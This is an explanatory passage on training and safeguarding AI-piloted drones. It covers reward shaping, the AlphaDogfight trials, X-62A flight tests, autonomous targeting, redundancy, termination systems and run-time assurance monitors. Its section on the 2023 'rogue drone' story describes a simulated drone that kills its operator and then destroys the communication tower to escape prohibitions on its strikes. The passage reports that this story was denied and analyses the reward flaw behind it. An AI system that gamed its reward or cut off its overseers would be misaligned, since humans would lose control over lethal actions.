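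The interceptor's designers expected these problems and built them into their simulator. In the simulation, the chance of detecting the target in a given frame is

0.05 + 0.95 × e^(−d/150),

where d is the distance in metres. That gives 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 and 18% at 300. But in test flights at Valkenburg, in the Netherlands, the real recogniser was less reliable than the team had anticipated. It struggled most when the interceptor approached from behind, where a fixed-wing drone looks very thin, and the background was unclear. The team had to replace the camera's detections with computed boxes around imaginary targets before it could test the rest of the system.

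### A policy learned by reward

Engineers usually train a manoeuvring policy by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), in *AlphaDogfight Trials*, describe the cycle. The simulator supplies the current situation, the policy picks an action, and the simulator returns the new situation with a reward, which may be negative. Training then adjusts the network so that actions leading to a higher total become more likely. The usual total is

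R = r₁ + γ × r₂ + γ² × r₃ + …,

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step. The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

A small change in γ can greatly change how much later rewards count. The interceptor's policy issues commands 50 times a second, so ten seconds is 500 steps. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward ten seconds away counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. With γ at 0.999, which van Hamersveld and colleagues used to encourage longer-term planning, it counts for about 61%.

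Early in training a policy almost never succeeds, so it would learn very little from a reward for success alone. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that should help, a practice called reward shaping. DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards tend to encourage behaviour that nobody intended. The interceptor earns points for getting closer to its target and for keeping it centred in the picture. Its designers made the bonus for an interception shrink with time, because otherwise the policy might have earned more by staying near the target than by hitting it.

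Preventing stalls took several attempts. The team first ended each simulated flight when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air exceeded 25 degrees. Many flights ended this way, but the policy did not learn to stay below the limit. The team could not penalise the angle itself, because a wing needs some angle to produce lift. A penalty that began only above a threshold worked.

The reward for keeping the target in the middle of the picture also made the interceptor more likely to chase it from behind, the view in which the recogniser performed worst. Each choice was reasonable on its own, but together they made recognition less reliable.

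### The "rogue drone" of 2023

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI testing, told a London conference about a drone that had turned on its operator. Verdict's *Claim that drone chose to kill its operator denied by US* quotes him as saying "We were training it in simulation" to find surface-to-air missiles, with a human approving or forbidding each strike. But the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so in his story it killed the operator who sometimes forbade a strike. The trainers then penalised killing the operator. According to Aviacionline's *USAF official denies that AI-controlled drone has turned against its human operator*, the drone next began destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

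The Royal Aeronautical Society, which had organised the conference, published a summary that called this "one simulated test" (passage reproduced in Willison, 2023). The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the Air Force denied it. Spokesperson Ann Stefanek said that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations" and that Hamilton's remarks had probably been taken out of context (Demarest, 2023, *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*).

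Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said in the correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reprints. He added that the Air Force would not need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Stefanek's explanation is rather generous, because "We were training it in simulation" sounds like a report of something that happened. But the correction and the denial agree, and Hamilton named no program and gave no data when he told the story.

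A simple example reproduces the flaw in the story. Suppose a drone finds ten missile sites and earns 10 points for each one it destroys, but the operator forbids four of the strikes. The designers later add a 50-point penalty for killing the operator.

| Behaviour | Points at first | Points with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Obey and destroy six sites | 60 | 60 |
| Kill the operator and destroy all ten | 100 | 50 |
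| Destroy the tower and destroy all ten | 100 | 100 |

Training favours the behaviour that earns the most points. The penalty makes killing the operator score worse than obeying, but there is no penalty for destroying the tower. The designers could add one, and the drone could still fly behind a hill, where the operator's orders do not reach it, and earn 100 points for the strike. The underlying mistake is that the drone earns points for forbidden strikes. If it earns points only for striking sites that the operator has approved, it gains nothing by cutting off the operator.

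This arithmetic does not prove that a real drone would behave like the one in the story. A policy learns only from what its simulator contains. To teach this behaviour, the simulator would need an operator the drone could attack, a tower, and a radio link that failed when the tower fell. The policy would also have to attack the operator by chance, often enough for the training to reinforce it. Programmers who only wanted to teach a drone to hit missile sites would have little reason to model any of this. And a policy whose numbers are frozen before take-off would not learn the behaviour during a mission.

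A milder version of the same flaw appeared in the interceptor. Van Hamersveld and colleagues report that policies trained with a looser penalty on the wing's angle kept swinging the elevator to its limits. The final policy, trained with a stricter penalty, kept the angle within bounds but swung the rudder aggressively from side to side. The penalty covered pitching and apparently did little to limit yawing.

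### What the AlphaDogfight agents did

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to test whether software could learn close-range air combat. Eight teams each trained a program, called an agent, to fly a simulated F-16. In August 2020 an agent from Heron Systems, a small company, beat the other teams' agents and then an experienced F-16 pilot, 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

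Heron's agent flew straight at its opponent, fired and veered away at the last moment. Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* says it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. American training rules keep pilots at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on gun attacks, at angles above 135 degrees. The simulator did not enforce these rules. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the DARPA programme, told Aviation Week's *DARPA* that both aircraft, including the human pilot's, "were violating routinely" the limits.

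Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, show how a reward can lead to such flying. They built Lockheed Martin's agent, which came second. It contained three separately trained policies, and a fourth network chose among them ten times a second. One policy manoeuvred for a commanding position behind the opponent, and the other two, the "shooters", concentrated on gun attacks.

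| What the reward took into account | Position policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing the nose at the opponent | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring hits and avoiding them | Yes | Yes |
| Staying above the minimum height | Yes | Yes |
| Being behind the opponent | Yes | No |
| Keeping a distance when behind the opponent | Yes | No |

The shooters' reward did not depend on the direction of attack, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Even the position policy lost points for being too close only when it was behind the opponent, because its designers meant the penalty to prevent overshooting, not collisions.

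The trials' scoring also encouraged close attacks. An aircraft did damage by keeping its nose pointed at the opponent, at a rate per second of

(3,000 − d) / 2,500,

where d was the distance in feet, between 500 and 3,000. The rate was 0.2 at 2,500 feet and 0.8 at 1,000 feet. It dropped to zero below 500 feet, which might look like a reason to keep away. But two aircraft closing at 1,500 feet per second cover the last 500 feet in a third of a second. An agent that kept firing for as long as it paid to do so had almost no time left to turn away.

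It is debatable whether this counts as misbehaviour. The human pilot, known by the call sign Banger, said that the training rules had given him habits the agent could exploit, and that in a real war he would love an autonomous aircraft to take such a shot. The 500-foot rule would not apply in combat either. But a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In the simulator, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft had lost all its "health", so debris never mattered. The head-on attack was therefore partly a good tactic and partly a result of the simulator leaving out debris.

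The agents had other advantages that a real drone would lack. They received the position and speed of both aircraft without sensor noise. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the turns, though he was also spared their strain. Javorsek, quoted in The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), suggested that the winner might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation.

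The trials also showed that designers can correct a weakness once they know about it. In earlier rounds, Heron's agents dropped below the minimum height, which counted as a crash, in almost half of their defensive situations. The company worked on this before the final. In the last fight Banger, who could change tactics between rounds, took the agent down towards that limit. The organisers did not allow the agents to learn during the event, but Heron's earlier training was enough to keep its agent above the limit. Another finalist's agent crashed three times that day.

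### From the simulator to the aircraft

A trained policy can behave differently when only the computer changes. Pope and colleagues ran the same networks with the same inputs on two types of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The agent acted 50 times a second, and the differences accumulated until some fights had a different winner. If a difference doubled every half second, it would grow about a millionfold in ten seconds. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, but had not confirmed it. They solved the problem by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the commands to two during training.

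A real aircraft differs from its simulation by much more than a rounding error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) compares several learned drone controllers in simulation and in experiments. One of its measures is

∫ t × |e| dt,

where e is the difference between the wanted and the actual value and t is the time since the start. Errors that persist therefore count more heavily than brief ones at the beginning. This measure was 35–60% worse in the experiments for every learning method. All the controllers still settled on the right value in the end, so the policies became less precise but did not fail.

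A trained policy's performance also depends on the autopilot, or low-level controller, beneath it. *BVR Sim* (2026) reports a test in which a combat policy trained only on a simulated F-16 flew four other types of aircraft. It won an average of 45.5% of its fights when the autopilot was set correctly for each type, but only 13.2% with the F-16's settings. These are recovered totals from an older experiment, so they are weak evidence about the training method, but the gap is large. The autopilot, not the AI pilot, was at fault in the YFQ-42A crash, and this experiment shows that bad autopilot settings can also make a sound AI pilot perform badly.

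Engineers try to prepare policies for such differences by varying the simulator during training, a method called domain randomisation. The interceptor's designers had a fairly crude model of their aircraft, which matched measured lift much better than measured side force. They varied the model's properties by up to 30%, so that the policy learned to fly a range of similar aircraft. If the real aircraft falls within that range, the policy should be able to fly it. The method helps when some of the simulator's values are wrong, but not when the simulator leaves something out; varying the weight of a simulated F-16, for example, would not teach a policy about debris.

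The interceptor's policy went on to intercept real, manoeuvring aircraft. This is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can control a real aircraft directly, since the network moved the control surfaces without an autopilot in between. But the team had trained more than 120 policies and describes the one that succeeded in flight, so the result doesn't show how often this would work. That policy also never reached the 75% interception rate it needed to advance past the eighth of ten planned training stages.

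### AI pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has tested trained policies on a full-size jet since December 2022, when developers loaded their agents onto the X-62A, a modified F-16 (DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023)). The aircraft is well suited to this because, according to Calspan's *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight*, its experimental control system works alongside the original flight computer instead of replacing it. The aircraft can disconnect the experimental system if it detects unsafe commands, which is a form of run-time assurance, and a safety pilot on board can also disconnect it.

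Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In 2023 the AI-controlled jet flew dogfights against crewed F-16s, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to head-on ones. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second from meeting. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights.

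Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* gives a slightly different account, in which the 21 flights came before the dogfights. It also reports that the earlier simulations had no rules about "how not to break the airplane". Engineers added such rules before the live flights, because an agent with no penalty for overloading the airframe could make turns too tight for a real F-16 to survive. The Air Force has kept the dogfight results secret.

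The absence of interventions is encouraging, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the aircraft ever disconnected the AI by itself. The software also kept changing, so the 21 flights did not test a single finished system. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, quoted an official on an Air Force autonomy project as saying that the team could update an agent and fly it again within hours. This lets engineers fix faults quickly, but retraining a network to correct one behaviour can change others, so after every update the earlier flights are weaker evidence of how the software will perform.

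Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the DARPA programme after Javorsek, told Breaking Defense that the first flights had revealed no "major problems" but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". *Autonomy for the World*, an account by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, gives an example. Pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively when lining up a gun attack. They suggested limiting its approach speed according to the distance, and the engineers added this limit to the training. The company says the next flights were more precise and safer. More simulated dogfights would not have revealed the problem if the simulator rewarded fast approaches and left out what made them difficult in the air. The tests required at least 1,000 feet between aircraft, twice the usual distance in training.

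In 2025 students at the Air Force's test pilot school and engineers from Lockheed Martin used the X-62A for a project called Have Remy, in which agents had to evade simulated missiles. The magazine Aerospace America reports that Lockheed developed dozens of agents in simplified, randomised simulations. At least five went on to about half a dozen live flights. Most of their manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots, but to go left, one agent banked right and pitched the nose down relative to the cockpit, so that the crew floated out of their seats.

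The manoeuvre turns an aircraft left, but pilots usually prefer to bank left and pull, which presses them into their seats. A reward based only on whether the missile hit would not teach an agent that preference. A drone has nobody aboard to be uncomfortable, but airframes usually tolerate less force in the direction this manoeuvre applies it, so a designer who forgot that limit could lose the aircraft. The project's participants said the agents had moved successfully from simulation to flight.

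Until 2026 the X-62A's agents relied heavily on simulated sensor data. In April 2026 an agent used a real infrared sensor to find and approach a T-38 training jet, and made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). This partly answers the objection that AlphaDogfight's agents received perfect information. But neither DefenseScoop nor the Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, gives the number of failed attempts, which would be needed to judge how reliable the agent was. Kohler's account adds that a parallel project tested stronger safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

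### Drone wingmen

The next step is to put such software on aircraft without a safety pilot. Anduril and General Atomics, the makers of the Air Force's first two drone wingmen, took different approaches. In September 2025 Anduril planned for its YFQ-44A to take off and land at the push of a button from its first flight. "There is no stick and throttle," Anduril vice president Diem Salmon said in *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (Losey, 2025). General Atomics replied that it always flew new aircraft by remote control at first, to collect better data and reduce risk.

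Anduril called its drone semiautonomous, but Salmon also described the planned first flight as "preplanned". A preplanned flight is automatic, however sophisticated the software is. It is a useful test of take-off, navigation and landing, but it doesn't show how a trained policy selects actions in combat.

The same caution applies to the YFQ-44A's flights from Edwards Air Force Base in April 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that ordinary airmen, not engineers or test pilots, flew it on several sorties. The purpose was to work out how to deploy and maintain the drones away from a large base, so the flights provide more evidence about practical handling than about the AI pilot.

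Shield AI, which trained agents for the X-62A, is also one of the companies developing the wingmen's mission autonomy software, and says it uses the same development methods across its programmes. The experience with the X-62A is therefore relevant to the wingmen, but they have a different airframe and different autopilots, and have nobody on board who could disconnect the AI.

### Letting the software choose a target

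A recognition error on an armed drone may kill the wrong people, which is worse than losing the drone to a bad manoeuvre. The best-known claim that a drone has attacked people autonomously comes from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts wrote that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone, was among the weapons that had pursued retreating fighters there. The panel described these weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator.

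The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do. It did not establish that one had selected a person and attacked without an order, though many headlines treated the description as proof that this had happened. The manufacturer says an operator makes that decision. Wreckage and video look the same whether a person or a program chose the target, but recorded commands or the drone's log could settle the question.

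In Ukraine, recognition software often has a narrower task. An operator picks the target, and the software tracks it on camera and steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. Van Hamersveld and colleagues note that most current interceptors are still under manual control during the final approach.

Hit rates are an incomplete measure of trained software because they can include strikes on the wrong target. Suppose 20 out of 100 drones hit something without the software and 50 do with it. If the software switched from the chosen lorry to a similar one nearby on five of those 50 flights, only 45 drones hit the right target, but the hit rate would still be 50%. Measuring recognition errors requires comparing the operator's choice with the object the drone struck, which is difficult when the drone and its video are gone.

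In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (September 2026) reported on a Swedish drone that had selected and bombed a target by itself, relying on a map that a human had drawn. The software chose the target as well as following it, which makes the drone autonomous and goes further than the final guidance common in Ukraine.

The map limits where the drone can make a mistake, and it can also make mistakes rarer. Suppose a recogniser detects 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. In a test with 500 of each, it flags 475 launchers and 5 other vehicles, so 99% of its flags are right. If the drone then searches an area with 2 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, it will flag about 2 launchers and 10 other vehicles. Only 16% of its flags are now right, although the recogniser works as well as before. If a person draws a smaller area that contains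 the 2 launchers and only 20 other vehicles, about 90% are right.

The map also has to be current. Suppose the launchers drive away before the drone arrives and the 20 other vehicles stay. If the recogniser's errors are independent, there is about an 18% chance that it flags at least one of those vehicles as a launcher, and any target the drone then chooses will be the wrong one.

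## Backups, termination devices and automatic safety monitors

Designers cannot find every fault in a drone before it flies, so they try to limit the damage when something fails. A backup can take over from a failed part, a termination device can bring down a drone that nobody controls, and an automatic monitor can override a command that would cause a crash. Each can also fail, and a termination device destroyed a working Global Hawk in 1999.

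### What "fail-safe" means in the air

A machine is fail-safe if a failure leaves it in a state that harms nobody. On the ground that usually means stopping. A train's air brakes, for example, come on automatically when a hose bursts and the pressure escapes. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers must choose another response, and the right one depends on its height, its position and what lies below.

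The right response to a failure depends on the drone's height. If the engine fails on a drone that can glide 15 metres for every metre of height it loses, then from 3,000 metres it can reach a runway 45 kilometres away in still air. From 50 metres it can glide only 750 metres and has to come down more or less straight ahead. Position matters just as much as height. Cutting the engine of the runaway Hellcat of 1956 would have been right while it was over the Pacific, but terrible if it was over Los Angeles.

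Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in their tutorial on automatic safety monitors, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that an aircraft that can land vertically can come to rest in a safe place, whereas an aeroplane may have to circle in clear airspace. Many lost-link procedures include such circling, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

### Two channels and one cause

DASH had no backups on board, so one failed part could lose the aircraft. Suppose that a drone has two control channels, that each fails once in 100 flights, and that either can fly the aircraft alone. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same flight with a probability of

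0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001,

or once in 10,000 flights.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut or a mistake by the same mechanic. The shared cause then strikes with a probability of 0.001, and each channel fails for its own reasons with a probability of 0.009. The drone loses both channels with a probability of

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

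or about once in 925 flights. The second channel still helps a great deal, but the drone is about 11 times as likely to lose both as the simple multiplication suggests.

Adding a third channel improves the figure only to about once in 1,000 if the same shared cause would also disable it. Halving the shared causes of the two-channel drone improves the figure to about once in 1,700, so separating the existing channels makes more sense than adding another. *Flight Termination System Design*, an American rule for launch vehicles, requires the redundant components of the system that destroys a stray rocket to be structurally, electrically and mechanically separate. The shared fraction is hard to estimate because double failures are rare and engineers may not think of a shared cause until it has happened.

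### Voting

A backup is useful only if the drone can identify which channel has failed. If one navigation computer gives a heading of 90 degrees and another gives 140, comparing the two does not show which is wrong. With a third computer that gives 91, the software can take the middle value, 91. The average would be 107, which is at least 16 degrees from every reading.

If each of the three computers gives a wrong answer once in 100 flights, and the failures are independent, at least two are wrong with a probability of

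3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about once in 3,400 flights. This is worse than the once in 10,000 for two channels, but that figure assumed that a failed channel could always be identified. Voting protects against a computer that keeps running and produces a believable wrong number.

Using three computers does not protect against a software mistake if all three run the same program. Given the same inputs, they produce the same wrong answer. Three copies of Watchkeeper's landing logic, fed the same laser readings, would all have registered a touchdown at 325 feet. Having separate teams write different programs for the same task helps against coding errors. But if the specification is wrong, as Watchkeeper's was, the teams may all follow it correctly and build the same mistake into their programs.

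### The X-47B's third approach

Voting worked well on the X-47B, a jet drone that the US Navy built to test carrier operations. On 10 July 2013 it landed twice on the carrier USS *George H.W. Bush*. On its third approach it was about four miles behind the ship, with its landing gear and arresting hook down (The Aviationist (2013)), when one of its three navigation computers developed a fault.

According to Nextgov's *Unmanned Aircraft Aborted Its Third Carrier Landing Attempt Following Computer Failure* (2013), the drone's three computers constantly checked one another for faults. When two of them detected that the third had failed, the drone pulled up and waited for instructions. Rear Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the Navy's drone programmes, called this an "autonomous wave off". It was an automatic one, and people then chose to send the drone to NASA's airfield at Wallops Island in Virginia,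 which was closer than its base at Patuxent River.

The two remaining computers could probably have landed the drone on the ship. But if they had then disagreed, the software would have had no majority to follow, with the drone a few seconds from a crowded deck. Going to Wallops gave the drone a fixed runway and more time. The Navy described the fault as minor in NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, and the drone flew home on 8 August. The diversion left the programme short of its goal of at least three carrier landings. FlightGlobal reports that a fourth attempt, on 15 July, also failed, because of a problem with test instruments, and the ship returned to port before the Navy could try again.

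On 21 June 2017, a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, began to break up near Lone Pine during a delivery flight within California, 49 minutes after take-off, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*. Defense Daily's *Faulty Navigational Data Caused 2017 Global Hawk Crash* reports that one of the drone's navigation units had supplied bad data, and that the drone then exceeded the speed its structure could withstand. Two units were active, but the system did not detect that one was wrong, and the drone kept following it.

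### How a range ends a flight

A flight termination system is a last resort for a drone that is heading towards people and cannot be turned back. American test ranges combine it with equipment that tracks the drone and receives data on its condition. The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), the current rulebook for these devices, calls the combination a flight safety system.

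Before the flight, safety staff draw a boundary that no wreckage may cross. A falling drone keeps moving forward, so the officer has to act well before it reaches the line. Without air resistance, a drone flying at 200 metres per second at an altitude of 12,000 metres would take about 49 seconds to fall and would travel almost ten kilometres forward in that time. If the officer needs five seconds to react, the drone covers another kilometre. Air resistance shortens the distance, but wind and gliding pieces can lengthen it.

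During the flight, the range's staff operate the termination console. The engineers testing the drone may not activate the console without the staff's approval, which is sensible because the engineers have the most to lose if the drone is destroyed. *Advanced Command Destruct System (ACDS) Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS)* (Tow, 2011) traces the signal from the officer's panel through an encoder, a transmitter and a high-power amplifier to an antenna. In the older, simpler version, the command is a sequence of three audio tones on a UHF radio signal. Two receivers on the drone decode it, and either can end the flight. Depending on the aircraft, this may involve firing an explosive charge, closing a fuel valve, releasing a parachute or moving the control surfaces so that the drone spirals down.

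The drone also carries logic that monitors its power supply and the received signal, and automatically ends the flight if both fail. Without this logic, the officer could not stop a drone that had lost its termination link.

Designers have to balance the risk of missed commands against the risk of false firings. Suppose that each receiver misses one command in 100 and fires falsely once in 10,000 flights, and that these errors are independent.

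| Arrangement | Misses a genuine command | Fires falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Either receiver can end the flight | Once in 10,000 | About once in 5,000 |
| Both receivers must agree | About once in 50 | Once in 100 million |

The first arrangement protects people below, and the second protects the drone. The launch-vehicle rule includes some of both. It requires a predicted reliability of 0.999 and allows no single fault that could block termination or trigger it in a way that endangers the public.

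### When a test drone needs such a device

The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) advises American range commanders on whether to let an experimental drone fly. Its basic principle is that a drone test should be no riskier than a test of a piloted aircraft. The simplest way to satisfy the criteria is to keep the drone over unpopulated land, if necessary using an independent termination system. The range also has to check that the drone's "fly home" software would keep it inside the assigned area if the link were lost.

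Otherwise, the expected number of casualties must be below one in a million flight hours, where a casualty means a serious injury or a death. As a rough estimate, this number is

crashes per hour × area hit per crash × people per unit of area.

A drone that crashes once in 1,000 hours and injures everyone within an area of 500 square metres would cause 0.5 casualties per million flight hours over desert with one inhabitant per square kilometre, which is acceptable. Over a town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone would cause 1,000. Moving the route therefore does more for safety than any realistic improvement to the aircraft.

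New drones have seldom flown enough hours for engineers to calculate a reliable crash rate. The council therefore also allows a judgement without numbers when there is a compelling need for the test, and the responsible commander accepts the remaining risk. This concession is reasonable, but it applies to the drones engineers know least about.

### The Global Hawk of March 1999

On 29 March 1999, the second Global Hawk built took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and crashed on the test range about 20 minutes later, injuring no one (Baker 1999, *Global Hawk UAV crashes at Edwards*). It had rolled onto its back at 400 miles per hour and dived, surprising the pilot of an F-16 flying alongside. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* adds that the drone had shut down its engine, erased its classified data and set its flaps for a spiral. The aircraft had cost $45 million.

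A Global Hawk drone in California was working properly when a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, more than 250 kilometres away, tried out the termination command while preparing a different Global Hawk test. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1999), the drone in California received both the command that armed the termination system and the one that fired it.

The drone was flying at 41,000 feet, or about 12,500 metres. "We were high enough that we received their signal," the programme manager, Bob Ettinger, told Norris, a FlightGlobal reporter. The rule of thumb for radio range over flat ground, 4.1 × √h kilometres with h in metres, gives nearly 460 kilometres at that height. However, staff had coordinated frequencies only within a single training area, and FlightGlobal reports that Edwards and Nellis were in different ones. Coordinating within one area suited low-flying aircraft,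 whose signals the horizon soon cuts off, much better than a drone at this altitude.

According to the news agency AP (1999), investigators said the drone had flown so high that it lost the signal from Edwards and picked up the next strongest. Height alone cannot explain this, because the drone was only about 75 kilometres from Edwards, and with equal transmitters the Edwards signal would have been about 11 times as strong as the other. Something else, perhaps the shape of an antenna's beam, must have weakened the Edwards signal. An Air Force officer told AP that no one was to blame. That may be fair to the team at Nellis, but whoever wrote the coordination rules did not account for how far away a high-flying drone can pick up signals.

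Neither arrangement of receivers in the table would have saved the aircraft, because the command was valid and both receivers would have decoded it. The ranges needed a way to address a command to one particular drone.

As a result, the Air Force ordered a study of encrypted termination links. According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001), an unintended command also ended the flight of a Strategic Target System missile about 55 seconds after launch in November 2001. Tow lists this among the events that led to the work. The new system sends a digital, encrypted message that should be rejected unless the receiver has the matching key. Its production equipment first flew on 9 July 2010, more than 11 years after the crash, and by March 2011 it had supported about 40 flights without a failure. However, a receiver loaded with the wrong key would also reject a genuine command.

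The 2025 standard addresses the coordination problem more directly by having a lead safety office assign the frequency when a programme uses several ranges, after consulting all the other affected ranges. This would have helped in 1999 only if someone had counted Nellis as an affected range even though it had no part in the flight. The standard still includes requirements for tone-based receivers, so encryption has not replaced the older method everywhere.

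Another option in the standard is an autonomous flight termination unit, which stores the flight boundary and termination rules on board and ends the flight without a command from the ground. Despite its name, the unit is automatic rather than autonomous. It removes the need for a radio link, which eliminates the fault that destroyed the Global Hawk. But it relies on position data, so a navigation error could make it destroy a drone that is on course or fail to destroy one that is off course.

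### A monitor with a way out

Unlike termination, which sacrifices the drone, run-time assurance tries to save it. A simple, trusted controller takes over from a complex one when the drone nears a safety limit. The complex controller may be a person, an ordinary program or a trained neural network. Hobbs and colleagues describe a monitor that checks each command before it reaches the control surfaces, and a backup controller that flies a recovery manoeuvre when the monitor rejects a command.

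The monitor has to act while a recovery is still possible, which may be long before the drone breaks any limit. Let x be the drone's state, including its position, speed and attitude. Let φ(x) be its safety margin, for example its height above the ground minus a buffer, which must never become negative. Let b(t, x) be the state the drone would reach by flying the recovery manoeuvre for t seconds from x. The drone can still recover if

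φ(b(t, x)) ≥ 0 for every t from 0 to T, and b(T, x) is in B.

Here T is the length of the manoeuvre, and B is a set of states in which the backup controller can keep the drone safe indefinitely, such as circling in clear air. The drone must stay within the limits throughout the manoeuvre and end it in one of these states.

At each check, the monitor predicts the state the drone would be in at the next check if it followed the new command. If the backup controller could still recover the drone from that state, the command goes through. Otherwise, the backup controller takes over while it can still recover the drone. As long as the predictions are right, a drone that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, whatever the complex controller commands.

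A drone might, for example, be descending at 60 metres per second over flat ground, need half a second to respond, and then be able to accelerate upwards at 20 metres per second squared. It would lose 30 metres before responding and 60²/(2 × 20) = 90 metres while pulling up, 120 metres in all. With a buffer of 50 metres, the recovery must therefore start no lower than 170 metres. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the drone falls 6 metres between checks, so the monitor must start the recovery at the first check below 176 metres. A recovery started at 150 metres, 100 metres above the buffer, would be too late to keep the drone out of it.

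Run-time assurance suits trained software because engineers can verify the monitor without understanding the network, and they do not have to verify it again each time they retrain the network. This matters when a team updates an AI pilot within hours. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify such controllers. It identifies the industry standard ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying them this way.

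### What the monitor cannot see

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that predicts the recovery. If the monitor in the example uses an upward acceleration of 20 metres per second squared but the overloaded drone can reach only 15, the pull-up takes 120 metres instead of 90 and uses up most of the buffer. A monitor that shared the YFQ-42A autopilot's wrong figures for weight and balance could have failed in the same way as the autopilot. A monitor should therefore have its own source for these figures, or a buffer large enough to cover errors in them.

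A monitor also works only for dangers that it can measure more reliably than the controller it supervises can. Height and distance from a boundary are good candidates. To check whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a lorry, the monitor would need another recogniser, which may make the same error as the first. Run-time assurance could therefore keep an armed drone inside the area a person has drawn on a map, but could not ensure that it picks the right target there.

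Several monitors can also interfere with each other. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines an aircraft with three. One prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area, another checks limits such as speed and the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and the third is a human safety pilot. The analysis concludes that the collision monitor must work within the thresholds of the other two. Otherwise the pilot might interrupt a recovery that was about to succeed. On a drone without a safety pilot, the software must also do the pilot's monitoring.

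A complete switch from one controller to the other can be rough. If the monitor hands control back as soon as the danger has passed, a stubborn controller may cause the same danger again, and the aircraft jerks back and forth. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which applies a gentler method to the X-62A, the modified F-16 used for AI pilots, criticises such monitors as disruptive. The gentler method uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in every safe state and zero at the edge of safety. The filter changes a command as little as possible while keeping

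dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but ever more slowly as it runs out. If h is measured in metres and α is 0.5 per second, the aircraft may use up a 100-metre margin at 50 metres per second, and a 10-metre margin at only 5. Hobbs and colleagues say that filters of this kind give smoother control but need more computing power, and the engineers have to find a suitable h, which is difficult for a complicated aircraft.

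### Pulling up without the pilot

The best evidence that such monitors work comes from crewed fighters. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which contains no trained software, compares an F-16's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice warning sounded in the cockpit, and the instructor, in another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unconscious pilot could not act on the warnings,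 much as a drone operator cannot act on a warning at the ground station after the link fails.

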